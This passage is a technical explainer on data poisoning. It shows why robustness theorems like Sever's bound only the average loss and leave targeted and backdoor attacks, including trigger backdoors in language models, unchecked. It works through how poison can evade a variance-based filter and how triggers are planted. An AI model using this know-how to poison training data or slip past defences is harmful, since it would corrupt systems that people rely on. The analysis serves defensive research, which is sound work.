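# Why robustness guarantees for the average loss do not stop targeted and backdoor poisoning

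## Data poisoning and the ways its damage is measured

In data poisoning, an attacker changes part of a machine-learning model's training set so that the trained model behaves differently from one trained on clean data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes two common ways to exploit how people assemble large datasets. An outsider can put corrupted material on the web for a scraper to collect, or send it directly to a system that learns from user submissions, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. Neither requires breaking into the developer's computers.

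How poisoning damage can be detected depends on the attacker's goal. A model that has become worse at everything will do badly on an ordinary accuracy test, but one that is wrong only on a single input the attacker cares about may score as well as before. This difference matters for the theory of robust training because many of its theorems concern average performance.

### Training as the minimisation of an average

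A spam filter will serve as the example. It turns each message into a list of numbers x, for instance how often each word of a vocabulary occurs, and each message has a label y, which is 1 for spam and 0 for good mail. The filter also has parameters w, the numbers that training adjusts. In a very simple filter w holds one weight per word, and the probability p that a message is spam rises with the weighted sum w·x:

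p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

A loss function ℓ(w; x, y) scores each answer. The usual choice here is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the correct label. It is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one.

Training searches for parameters that make the average loss over the n training messages small:

F(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

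The search uses the gradient ∇F(w), the vector that gives the slope of F in each parameter. The algorithm takes a small step against the gradient, recomputes it, and repeats until it is nearly zero, at an approximate stationary point. Because F is an average over the n training messages, its gradient is the average of their individual gradients. In the simple filter, each message's gradient is (p − y)x. A message labeled "spam" but with a low p therefore raises the weight of every word it contains, so anyone who can write training messages can influence the weights.

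What a developer cares about is future mail rather than the training messages. The clean loss is the expected loss on the distribution D of uncorrupted mail:

L(w) = E[ℓ(w; x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from D

Nobody can compute this expectation exactly, so developers estimate performance on held-out clean messages, usually by counting errors instead of averaging losses. The clean test error is the share of those messages that the filter gets wrong, and clean accuracy is the share it gets right. A bound on the clean loss also bounds the expected error. When the simple filter errs, it has given the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that message is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The error rate on D therefore cannot exceed L(w)/0.69. For example, if the clean loss is 0.07, the error rate is at most about 10%.

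### The contamination model

Any proof about poisoned training must specify what the attacker can do. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) uses the ε-contamination model, a standard definition from robust statistics. In this model, n clean examples are drawn from D, and the attacker inspects them all and replaces any εn of them with arbitrary examples. The learner receives the resulting set without being told which examples are genuine. With 10,000 messages and ε = 0.01, the attacker deletes 100 genuine messages of their choice and writes 100 new ones, including the labels.

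The effect on training follows from the average above. Write g_clean for the mean gradient of the remaining genuine messages and g_poison for the mean gradient of the attacker's. The learner sees

∇F(w) = (1 − ε) · g_clean + ε · g_poison

and ordinary training stops where this sum is close to zero, so where g_clean ≈ −(ε/(1 − ε)) · g_poison. At ε = 1% the poisoned messages need a mean gradient 99 times as long as the clean one to hold the parameters at a point that the clean messages alone would push them away from. That sounds like a lot, but the contamination model puts no limit on the size of a corrupted example. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that in problems as basic as linear regression a single corrupted example can move the minimum substantially. Their method, Sever, belongs to the gradient filters, which remove examples with outlying gradients.

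This threat model deliberately gives the attacker more power than most experiments do. In the experiments with Sever, the attacker can add examples but not delete them. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, assumes an attacker who writes the body of an email but not its headers, and whose messages always enter the training set labeled as spam. A guarantee against the stronger attacker also covers these cases. It does not cover an attacker who runs the training, which can happen when a firm outsources training or downloads a trained model from a stranger.

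The share ε may also not be the right quantity to watch. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more clean text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens (the word fragments that such models read) for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An error bound that shrinks with ε would therefore tighten as the models grew, even though the attack still worked.

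### Three aims for one spam filter

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by the failure the attacker wants to cause. Its categories apply directly to the spam filter.

An indiscriminate attack on a spam filter aims to cause more errors on all kinds of ordinary mail, perhaps so that users switch the filter off. Nelson and colleagues tried this on SpamBayes, a widely used filter at the time, which scores words by counting them rather than by following gradients. Their attack emails contained tens of thousands of common words. After SpamBayes was trained on these emails as spam, it treated everyday words as signs of spam. When the attacker controlled 1% of a training set of 10,000 messages, the best practical version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of good mail. The attack emails were much longer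 than genuine ones. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the genuine mail combined.

A targeted attack aims at one message or a few. Suppose a fraudster wants one forged invoice to reach a company's accounts department. The fraudster poisons the training set with the invoice's text in mind, and later sends the invoice unaltered. The fraudster needs to know the text in advance because, as Cinà and colleagues note, an attack built for specific inputs should not be expected to work on others, even of the same class. Nelson and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the attacker wants a legitimate message blocked, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. They picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target changed its classification 60% of the time.

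A backdoor attack aims at every message that carries a certain mark, called the trigger. The attacker takes ordinary spam, adds an odd phrase at the foot, and gets these messages into the training set with the label "good mail". After training, the filter should pass any spam with the phrase. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines a trigger through a function patch(x) that changes an input without changing its true label. Spam with the added phrase is still spam, so a filter that passes it is wrong. The trigger can be visible. Unlike the fraudster with the invoice, the backdoor attacker has to act again after training, by adding the trigger to each message.

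Papers define these terms differently. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) both count backdoors as a kind of targeted attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "availability poisoning" for indiscriminate attacks and treats targeted and backdoor attacks as violations of integrity. Nelson and colleagues use "availability attack" for any attack that blocks good mail, including the one on a single bid. Here, "targeted" refers only to attacks on chosen inputs that the attacker leaves unaltered. Backdoors are a separate category because a different metric is needed to detect them.

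### Which number reveals each attack

The damage from an indiscriminate attack is measured by clean test error. NIST notes that developers can usually detect such attacks by monitoring standard performance metrics, since the degradation is large. Research on gradient filters has tended to use the same measure. In their spam experiment with Sever, which used Enron emails, Diakonikolas and colleagues report only test error. Poisoning 1% of the data raised it from 3% to between 13.4% and 20.5% for the baseline methods.

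A targeted attack is measured by the prediction on the chosen input, and on a single input it either succeeds or fails. To rate an attack method, researchers repeat it on many targets and report the share of successes, as with the 20 emails above. Clean accuracy is a poor substitute, even when a defender uses it carefully. Nelson and colleagues built a defence that trained a small filter with and without each suspect email and compared the errors on 50 other messages. It caught every email from the indiscriminate attack without a false alarm, but it could not distinguish the targeted attack's emails from ordinary spam. They explain that the targeted attack harms a future message, so the harm may not show up on the messages at hand. The experiment was small, and they call it preliminary, but this explanation does not depend on the experiment's size.

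For a backdoor the number is the attack success rate on triggered inputs. If t is the label the attacker wants and h is the trained model, Manoj and Blum define it as

Pr[h(patch(x)) = t], with x drawn from the clean inputs whose true label is not t

In the spam filter, this is the share of marked spam that gets through. It needs a baseline, because some marked spam would get through even without poisoning. Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023), in *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, used two quotations as triggers, one at a time. They added the trigger to a tenth of the spam in the training set and relabelled those messages as good. A filter trained on clean data let through 12% of spam with one quotation and 25% with the other, presumably because a quotation makes a message look more like ordinary correspondence. After poisoning, the figures were 100% and 99.4%. Clean accuracy rose from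 97.4% and 97.2% to 97.9% in both cases, a difference of a few emails in a test set of about 760. The dataset is small, and the attacker also trains the filter, which the contamination model does not allow. Still, a customer who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the clean filter.

Larger models show the same pattern. In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter language model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They measured the attack success rate, the clean accuracy (here the share of outputs that stayed in English when there was no trigger) and a "near-trigger accuracy" for phrases that only resemble the trigger. The success rate came close to 100%, and neither accuracy fell. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had entered the data.

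The table below compares the measures for the spam filter, using invented figures. The clean test set contains no marked messages, and the "chosen message" is the forged invoice, which the filter should block.

| Training data | Clean test accuracy | Chosen message | Marked spam let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | blocked | 5% |
| Indiscriminate attack | 74% | blocked | 30% |
| Targeted attack | 97% | let through | 5% |
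| Backdoor attack | 97% | blocked | 99% |

Clean accuracy reveals only the indiscriminate attack. The other columns would reveal the targeted attack and the backdoor, but the developer cannot fill them in. A developer needs only a sample of clean mail to estimate clean accuracy, but has to know which message the attacker chose to check that message, and has to know the mark to measure the attack success rate. In practice only the attacker knows these, so a developer who wants assurance against either attack needs a proof that holds for unknown messages and marks.

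Proofs for gradient filtering show that, under suitable conditions, the clean loss of a model trained on contaminated data is bounded, or at least the gradient of that loss is, whatever the attacker put into the training set. A bound on the loss limits how far clean accuracy can fall. It is an open question how much, if anything, the bound implies about how the model classifies the forged invoice and the marked spam.

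## What gradient filtering proves about the average loss

The gradient of the clean loss, ∇L(w), is a mean over uncorrupted examples. Estimating it from contaminated training data is therefore a case of robust mean estimation, a standard problem in statistics where the goal is to find the mean of a distribution from a sample in which an attacker has replaced a fraction ε of the points. If the estimate is close at every step, gradient descent still ends near a stationary point of the clean loss. Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues trace the first general methods for outlier-robust training to this idea in *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing* (2024).

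Filtering is difficult because gradients have many dimensions. Suppose gradients have d coordinates and the genuine ones vary around their mean with standard deviation σ in every direction. A typical genuine gradient then lies about σ√d from the mean. An attacker who controls a fraction ε of the gradients can place them all at that same distance, on one side. No poisoned gradient is unusually far out, but together they move the mean by about εσ√d. In the Enron spam data, where d is 5,116, 1% of poison could move it by 0.7σ. Removing the longest gradients does not help against this. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026) note in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* that the errors of efficient coordinate-by-coordinate estimators also grow with the dimension. The Tukey median is optimal for Gaussian data, but it is NP-hard to compute.

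### The Sever algorithm

The poison in this example does leave a trace. To move the mean far, the poisoned gradients have to agree on a direction, and that raises the variance of the whole sample in that direction. Sever finds the direction of greatest variance and removes examples that lie far out along it:

1. Fit the model to the current training set with any ordinary learner, which gives parameters w.
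2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each example's loss at w.
3. Centre the gradients by subtracting their mean ḡ.
4. Find the unit vector v along which the centred gradients vary most. This is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has the centred gradients as its rows.
5. Give each example the score τᵢ = (v · (gᵢ − ḡ))², its squared projection onto v.
6. If the mean score is below a threshold of order σ², return w. Otherwise remove high-scoring examples and go back to step 1.

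(The published pseudocode compares the total score with a multiple of σ, but the proof needs a mean score of order σ².)

In step 6, the filter draws a number T uniformly at random between zero and the highest score, and removes every example that scores T or more. An example with half the highest score therefore has a 50% chance of removal.

In the simple spam filter, an email's gradient is (p − y)x, so a hundred poisoned emails with the same vocabulary and the same false label all push the weights the same way, while genuine emails push them in many directions. If the poison has enough influence to matter, v will point roughly along its shared vocabulary and the poisoned emails will get high scores.

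### The theorem and its conditions

The guarantee assumes nothing about the poison. Its conditions concern a set of at least (1 − ε)n good examples, and they must hold at every parameter vector w in the region where the learner searches:

- **Variance:** the gradients of the good examples have variance at most σ² in every direction. In matrix notation, Cov[∇ℓᵢ(w)] ⪯ σ²I.
- **Sampling:** the mean gradient of the good examples differs from ∇L(w) by at most σ√ε.

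The learner in step 1 can be approximate. It only has to find parameters at which the mean gradient of the examples it received has length at most γ. Under these conditions, Theorem 2.1 of Diakonikolas and colleagues shows that with probability at least 9/10 Sever returns a (γ + O(σ√ε))-approximate stationary point of the clean loss:

‖∇L(w)‖ ≤ γ + O(σ√ε)

The O notation omits a constant factor. If w lies on the edge of the search region, the bound guarantees only that no step staying inside the region lowers the clean loss faster than this rate. The error does not grow with the dimension, and the theorem also covers non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks.

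The proof first shows that each round removes, on average, at least as many poisoned examples as good ones. An example's chance of removal is proportional to its score, and the variance condition ensures that the poisoned examples have a larger total score than the good ones whenever the mean score is above the threshold. As a result, with probability at least 9/10, the filter removes at most 11εn examples over the whole run.

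When the filter stops, the remaining set still differs from the good set because some poison has survived and some good examples have been removed. Both groups contain on the order of εn examples, and the squared projections of their gradients in any direction add up to at most roughly nσ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the projections add up to at most about √(εn · nσ²) = nσ√ε. Dividing by n shows that they shift the mean by at most about σ√ε. The learner has already reduced the mean gradient of the remaining examples to γ, so the clean gradient can exceed γ only by a term of order σ√ε.

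This argument requires two thirds of the sample to remain after filtering. Because filtering can remove up to 11εn examples, the argument covers values of ε up to about 3%. Oliveira and colleagues analyse related methods that reweight examples instead of deleting them, and their proofs hold when the methods trim less than a third of the sample.

### Where the scale σ√ε comes from

Take a single direction in which the genuine gradients have variance σ², and let the attacker put all the poison at a distance δ from their mean. The mean of the mixture moves by εδ. Its variance becomes

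(1 − ε)σ² + ε(1 − ε)δ²

which is about εδ² more than before. A filter that tolerates a small multiple of σ² will not react while εδ² stays below about σ², so the poison can hide at distances up to about δ = σ/√ε. At that distance it moves the mean by ε · σ/√ε = σ√ε.

With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, poison at δ = 10 raises the variance from 1 to about 2 and moves the mean by 0.1. Poison at δ = 100 would move the mean by 1, but it would also raise the variance to about 100, and the filter would start removing examples. The constant in the theorem depends on how much variance the filter allows. The proof uses a threshold of 12σ², which allows poison at up to about δ = 33, enough to move the mean by 0.33.

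A lemma in *Online Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) gives the same relation in general form. For clean data with variance close to 1 in every direction, the error of the mean is at most of order √(ε × excess variance), plus a term for imperfections in the clean sample. In the example, the first term is √(0.01 × 1) = 0.1.

A better filter cannot improve much on this without further assumptions. Suppose 99% of the values in a sample are 0 and 1% are 10. The true mean is 0 if the 10s are poison, but if the whole sample is genuine, the mean is 0.1 and the variance is about 1. Any estimate misses one of these means by at least 0.05. *Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares* (2017) describes the √ε error as optimal for general distributions, up to constant factors. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) presents an efficient algorithm that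 attains the optimal error, again up to constants, for any ε below one half.

Stronger assumptions about the clean data would reduce how far poison can move the mean while passing as genuine data. If the fourth moment of the genuine gradients is also bounded by 1, a genuine 1% of the data can lie no further than about 3.2 from the mean, because 0.01 × 3.2⁴ is already about 1. Poison at that distance moves the mean by only 0.03. However, it also adds only 0.1 to the variance, and detecting such a small excess requires knowing the clean variance accurately. Oliveira and colleagues report that for a general unknown covariance, filtering and reweighting methods still have the σ√ε error, and that evidence suggests no efficient algorithm can do better without far more data.

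σ matters as much as ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that real gradients often vary a lot in a few directions and little in the others. Because σ has to bound the variation in the direction where it is largest, the guarantee allows the poison a larger effect in every direction.

### From a small gradient to a small loss

A stationary point can still be a poor solution, so a developer would like a bound on the loss itself. Convexity provides one. Let w* be the best parameter vector in the search region. If L is convex, its slope along the straight line from w to w* is never steeper than at the ends, so the difference in loss is at most that slope times the distance. For a region of radius r, this gives

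L(w) − L(w*) = O((σ√ε + γ) · r)

The bound improves if L is ξ-strongly convex, which means that its slope changes by at least ξ per unit of distance in every direction. A point with a small gradient must then be close to w*, within a distance of order (σ√ε + γ)/ξ, a fact that also limits how far individual predictions can move. The loss bound becomes

L(w) − L(w*) = O((εσ² + γ²)/ξ)

With σ = 1, ε = 0.01, γ = 0 and all hidden constants set to 1, the convex bound is 0.1r. The strongly convex bound is 0.01 for ξ = 1.

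The result is weaker for the spam filter. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove an excess loss of order ε^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, for logistic regression (the simple filter from the previous section) and for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained with a different loss. They assume that the inputs have bounded second moments and that not too many lie near any one hyperplane. The exponent comes from the radius of the region they search. For support vector machines this radius is ε^(−1/4), and √ε times ε^(−1/4) is ε^(1/4).

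At ε = 0.01, the bound on excess loss is 0.32, even if the hidden constant is only 1. Each error the simple filter makes has a loss of at least 0.69, so an excess loss of 0.32 is compatible with an extra 46 percentage points of errors. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a useful spam filter at that level of contamination. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) studies learners that also guard against shifts in the data distribution. It obtains bounds of order √ε in general and ε^(1/4) for support vector machines.

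Neural networks have non-convex losses, so only the bound on the gradient applies to them. Li and colleagues strengthen it by filtering second derivatives as well as gradients. Their algorithm finds a point where the clean gradient is of order σ_g√ε and no direction has curvature below about −σ_H√ε, where σ_g and σ_H bound the spread of the gradients and of the second derivatives. This rules out clear saddle points, where the gradient is near zero but the loss curves downward in some direction. The algorithm needs on the order of d²/ε examples, where d is the number of parameters. For a network with a million parameters and ε = 0.01, that is on the order of 10¹⁴ examples.

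The same paper includes the special case of low-rank matrix sensing, where the task is to recover a matrix from linear measurements of it. If the genuine measurements contain no noise, the genuine gradients become less spread out as the estimate approaches the true matrix, which leaves less room for poison to go undetected. The algorithm then recovers the matrix exactly if ε is small enough for the problem.

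### The best possible rate for convex losses

Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, settled how small the excess loss can be for convex problems in general. Their algorithm makes a robust estimate of the gradient at every step of gradient descent. With high probability it achieves, up to logarithmic factors,

L(w) − L(w*) = O(D_W · σ · (√ε + √(d/n)))

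where D_W is the diameter of the search region. The √ε term is the damage from poison, and √(d/n) is the ordinary error from having a finite sample. The poison term dominates once n exceeds about d/ε, or half a million examples for d = 5,000 and ε = 0.01.

The corruption term is no smaller than Sever's. What improves is the amount of data and the assumptions. Gao and colleagues found a mistake in the sample-size calculation for Sever and corrected it to roughly

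dG²/(εσ²) + dG⁴/σ⁴

where G is the largest distance between any single gradient and the mean gradient. If the gradients have variance σ² in every direction, G is at least σ√d, so this number grows at least as fast as d³. If G is infinite, as it is for some simple problems with Gaussian data, the result does not apply at all. Gao and colleagues avoid G by estimating gradients only at the points of a fine grid over the search region and using the nearest grid point at each step. They then need a smooth average loss, but the losses of single examples can be irregular.

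A matching lower bound also holds. On some convex problems, every algorithm has an excess loss of order D_W · σ · (√ε + √(d/n)) with probability at least one half, so neither more computation nor a better filter can remove the √ε term for this class of problems.

Other work bounds the error rate instead of the loss. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) describes results that reduce the error on clean data to about 3ε/2 for families of classifiers with finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family is. These results require a learner that can randomise its predictions. At ε = 1% the bound is about 1.5%, again averaged over clean inputs.

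### Experiments on drug and spam data

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a simpler version of Sever, without the random threshold or the stopping rule. It runs for a fixed number of rounds and in each round removes a fixed share of the examples, those with the highest scores. They compared it with six baselines, including filters that score examples by their loss or by the length of their centred gradient.

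The drug data came from the ChEMBL database, with 3,084 training points of 410 features each. The task was to predict a level of protein activity with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. The attack pushed all the weights towards zero, so that the model would give the same prediction for every input. With 10% poison, Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42 on the test set, against 1.51 to 2.33 for the baselines and 1.23 without poison. Once there was enough poison, most of the baselines did worse than no filtering, because they mainly removed genuine points.

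For the Enron emails, the model was a support vector machine trained on 4,137 messages. The attacks came from an algorithm in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), run with 96 different settings. At 1% poison, Sever's worst test error was 7.34%, roughly half that of the best baseline but more than twice the 3% error on clean data. At 3% poison, its worst error was 13.53% after two rounds of filtering. Six of the 48 attacks examined caused the high errors, and a third round reduced the error to 7.4% or less for all six; some of the poisoned emails had zero gradient until the filter had removed others.

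These experiments do not test the theorem, because the datasets are far too small. Up to constants and logarithms, the result for support vector machines requires d/ε examples, about 500,000 for the Enron data at 1% poison. The result for linear regression requires d⁵/ε², about 10¹⁵ for the drug data at 10%. Sever still worked well, which is encouraging for practice, but the evidence that it protects these models comes only from the attacks that the researchers tried.

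All of those attacks were indiscriminate, and the experiments measured only the overall test error. Nobody checked whether the poison changed the classification of an email chosen in advance, and none of the attacks used a trigger. Indiscriminate poisoning is still a real threat. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, reduced neural networks to random-level accuracy with as little as 1% poison, although their attacker knew the model's weights and could write new poison at every training step.

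### An earlier certificate for the average loss

The focus on average loss predates Sever. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies defenders who discard every point outside a permitted set, such as points too far from the centre of their class, and then train on the rest. The paper adds the clean training loss to ε times the largest loss any permitted point can have, and the smallest value of this sum over all parameter vectors is an approximate upper bound on the test loss under any attack. The bound assumes that training and test loss are close and that the filter removes little important clean data.

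Unlike Sever's theorem, this method gives a numerical bound for a given dataset. For an idealised defender who knows the true class centres, Steinhardt and colleagues certified test errors of at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 (images of handwritten ones and sevens) and 10% on Dogfish (images of dogs and fish) with 30% added poison. When the defender had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, an attack with 30% poison raised the error on MNIST-1-7 to 40%. On IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even against the idealised defender. Steinhardt and colleagues say they study attacks on overall test loss, not targeted attacks on individual examples.

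### What the guarantee covers

Sever's theorem is very general in some respects. It holds for:

- every set of replacements for up to εn training examples, whatever the attacker wants to achieve with them;
- every model and loss that meet the variance and sampling conditions throughout the search region;
- every direction in parameter space, since it bounds the length of the whole gradient.

Its conclusion, however, concerns only the average loss L(w) over D, not the loss on a particular test input or on inputs from outside the clean distribution. The forged invoice counts towards L(w) only in proportion to how often such messages occur in ordinary mail, and marked spam does not count at all if ordinary mail never carries the attacker's mark.

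## Why a small average loss allows errors on chosen inputs

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove an inequality about the parameters that Sever returns: ‖∇L(w)‖ ≤ α, where α stands for the whole allowance γ + O(σ√ε). The argument that this inequality cannot rule out a targeted attack has two premises:

1. Every parameter vector whose clean gradient is no longer than α satisfies the inequality. Call these the accepted vectors. The theorem does not determine which of them Sever returns.
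2. Some accepted vectors give the wrong answer on the input that the attacker has chosen.

If both premises are true, a spam filter can meet the theorem's guarantee and still let the forged invoice through. Only the second premise needs an example, since the first restates the theorem.

One objection to this argument is that an attacker cannot set the model's parameters directly. They can only supply training examples, some of which the filter may remove before the learner computes w from the rest. A harmful accepted vector might exist without any poisoned training set leading to it. Sever would then protect chosen inputs in practice, although its theorem does not prove this.

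### How large a group can go wrong

Take a group S of inputs that has probability q under the clean distribution, for example all invoices. The clean loss is a weighted sum of the loss on the group and the loss on everything else:

L(w) = q · L_S(w) + (1 − q) · L_rest(w)

The mean gradient splits in the same way as the mean loss. If no single loss exceeds M, the group adds at most qM to the mean loss. Similarly, the group's contribution to the mean gradient has length at most qG if no example has a gradient longer than G.

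In the simple spam filter, a message's gradient is (p − y)x. Suppose x has a 1 for each word that occurs in the message and a 0 for every other word. For a message with 100 different words, x has length √100 = 10, and a fully confident error produces a gradient of length 10. If no message has more than 100 different words, G is 10. With σ = 1, ε = 1% and all hidden constants set to 1, the allowance α is 0.1. A group that makes up q = 1% of all mail contributes at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 to the average gradient, which equals the allowance. The filter could therefore misclassify every message in that group if the gradients on the remaining mail average to zero.

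This estimate is cautious because it assumes that all the gradients in the group point the same way. If they partly cancel, the group can be larger. It can also be larger if the errors are less confident, because their gradients are shorter. If the filter gives the correct label a probability just under one half for each message in the group, the gradients have length 5 and the group can make up 2% of mail. The estimate also depends on the constant used. With the variance threshold from Sever's proof, poison could move the mean by 0.33, so the group could make up 3.3% of mail.

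The mean loss is also insensitive to errors on a small group of messages. If the filter never gives the correct label a probability below 1%, the largest possible loss is ln 100, about 4.6, so misclassifying every message in a group that makes up 1% of the total adds at most 0.046 to the mean. If the forged invoice accounts for one in a million genuine messages, an error on it adds at most 0.00001 to the gradient, a ten-thousandth of the allowance.

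This arithmetic shows only that the inequality allows such errors. The model must also be able to make them without changing its other predictions much. In high dimensions, even a linear model can do this, although each of its weights affects every message that contains the corresponding word.

### A parameter error aimed at one input

In this example, a linear regression has 500 independent features, each drawn from a standard Gaussian. The labels are y = w*·x plus noise of variance 1, and the loss is ½(w·x − y)². Training returns w = w* + Δ, where the error Δ has length 0.1.

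For this distribution the clean gradient at w is exactly Δ, so its length is 0.1. Near w* the individual gradients have variance of about 1 in every direction, and at ε = 1% the allowance is also 0.1, with constants omitted as before, so w is accepted. The error raises the mean loss by ½ × 0.1² = 0.005, compared with the 0.5 that the noise causes.

The score of an input x moves by Δ·x. For ordinary inputs, this change is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, so fewer than one score in a million moves by more than 0.5. The attacker's target is also a typical input, with a length of about √500, or 22.4. But if Δ points in the same direction as the target, the target's score moves by 0.1 × 22.4, or about 2.2.

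The mean loss averages over inputs drawn after Δ is fixed, and a random input in 500 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. A targeted attacker knows the input before Δ is fixed and can try to produce a Δ aligned with it. More features make this easier. With 5,000, the same rise in mean loss would move the target's score by about 7.1.

We can check the objection about reachability in this example. Suppose that 1% of the training set consists of copies of the target's features, with a label about 2.7 above the score that w* gives the target. In a large sample, w* + Δ minimises the loss on this mixture. At w* + Δ, the poisoned gradients lie at a distance of 10 from the clean mean. As in the earlier example with the same numbers, this only doubles the variance, so the filter in Sever's proof removes nothing and returns w. A filter that looks for large losses would also miss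 these examples, because the trained model's error on them is only 0.44, less than the typical noise on genuine data. Searching for duplicates, which is a different defence, would find them at once.

### When strong convexity protects every input

The same example shows a limit on the attacker. An error of length 0.1 cannot move the target's score by more than 2.2, whatever direction it takes. If the clean loss is ξ-strongly convex, this kind of limit follows from a small excess loss. Strong convexity implies that

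L(w) − L(w*) ≥ (ξ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²

and therefore that

‖w − w*‖ ≤ √(2(L(w) − L(w*))/ξ)

In the regression example ξ is 1, so an excess loss of 0.005 gives a parameter error of at most 0.1. A linear model's score on any input x, including one the attacker picked in advance, then changes by at most ‖x‖ times the parameter error, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

If the sign of the score decides the class, an input keeps the class that w* gives it when its margin |w*·x| is larger than the possible change in its score. The developer does not know w*, but can use the trained model w instead. If |w·x| exceeds the bound on the change in score, w* must give the same sign. For such inputs, the guarantee about the average also guarantees that the trained model predicts the same class as w*.

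The number of protected inputs depends on how the margins compare with the bound. The table uses the regression example, in which inputs have a length of about 22.4 and the scores have a standard deviation equal to the length of w*.

| Parameter error bound | Largest change in score | Inputs protected if ‖w*‖ = 1 | Inputs protected if ‖w*‖ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 82% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.5% | 82% |
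| 0.33 | 7.4 | almost none | 46% |

The first row corresponds to ε = 0.01% and the second to ε = 1%, both with the constants omitted. The third uses the larger constant for ε = 1%. All three assume that the learner searches only near w*. The gradients vary more at greater distances from w*, so a wider search region requires a larger σ and protects fewer inputs.

The bound is usually vacuous for the spam filter. The curvature of the filter's loss along a single word's weight is at most a quarter of the share of messages that contain the word, or 0.000025 for a word found in one message in 10,000. The clean loss therefore hardly depends on the weights of rare words, even though a forged invoice may contain several of them.

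A developer can make the loss strongly convex by adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², but for rare words almost all the curvature then comes from the penalty, so ξ is close to λ. The gradient bound limits the parameter error to α/ξ, which is 100 for α = 0.1 and λ = 0.001. The best vector w* has length at most about 37, because its penalized loss cannot exceed ln 2, the loss of the all-zero vector. A bound of 100 therefore does not exclude −w*, which reverses every prediction. At α = 0.1, the bound protects no input if ξ is below about 0.007. A larger penalty tightens the bound, but it also shrinks the weights and therefore the margins.

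This exception does not apply to neural networks, where two parameter vectors with equally small clean gradients can lie far apart.

### What poisoned training can reach

The regression example resolves the objection for squared loss, and there is a partial theory for other losses. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) defines a parameter vector as reachable if some set of poisoned examples makes the mean gradient over the clean and poisoned training data zero at that vector. For least-squares regression, any positive share of poison makes every vector reachable if the poisoned examples are unrestricted.

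Logistic regression behaves differently. Lu and colleagues show that no poison can produce w if the ratio of poisoned to clean examples is below

τ = max(w·∇L(w) / 0.28, 0)

where ∇L is the gradient on the clean training data. If w·∇L(w) is 0.1, the attacker needs poison amounting to 36% of the clean data. The objection therefore has some force, since an accepted vector can be out of reach for an attacker with 1%.

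For a linear classifier, however, the attacker can often avoid this threshold. The quantity w·∇L(w) measures how fast the clean loss rises when all the weights grow in proportion. Lu and colleagues find that when it is negative, any amount of poison is enough to reach w. If w does better than random guessing, shrinking it far enough makes w·∇L(w) negative, so the attacker can reach the shrunken vector. That vector makes the same error on the target as w, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes a linear classifier's confidence but not its predictions.

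These results allow poisoned examples of any size, but a filter or a human inspector would reject very large ones. Experiments with neural networks use much more restricted poison. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who makes small changes to training images and leaves their correct labels in place. The attacker chooses the changes so that the images' combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the target image with a false label. Ordinary training on the altered images then also moves the model towards the false label. The regression example uses the same kind of alignment, but here the alignment has to persist while the network trains.

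Geiping and colleagues altered 0.1% of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing each pixel value by less than 8. A network trained from scratch on the altered dataset misclassified the target image. They note that targeted attacks do not noticeably reduce training or validation accuracy.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how much this attack's success varies between targets. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They took the first 100 test images of planes and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes, which gave 900 pairs of image and class. Each pair had eight training runs with 1% poison. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave the class the attacker wanted.

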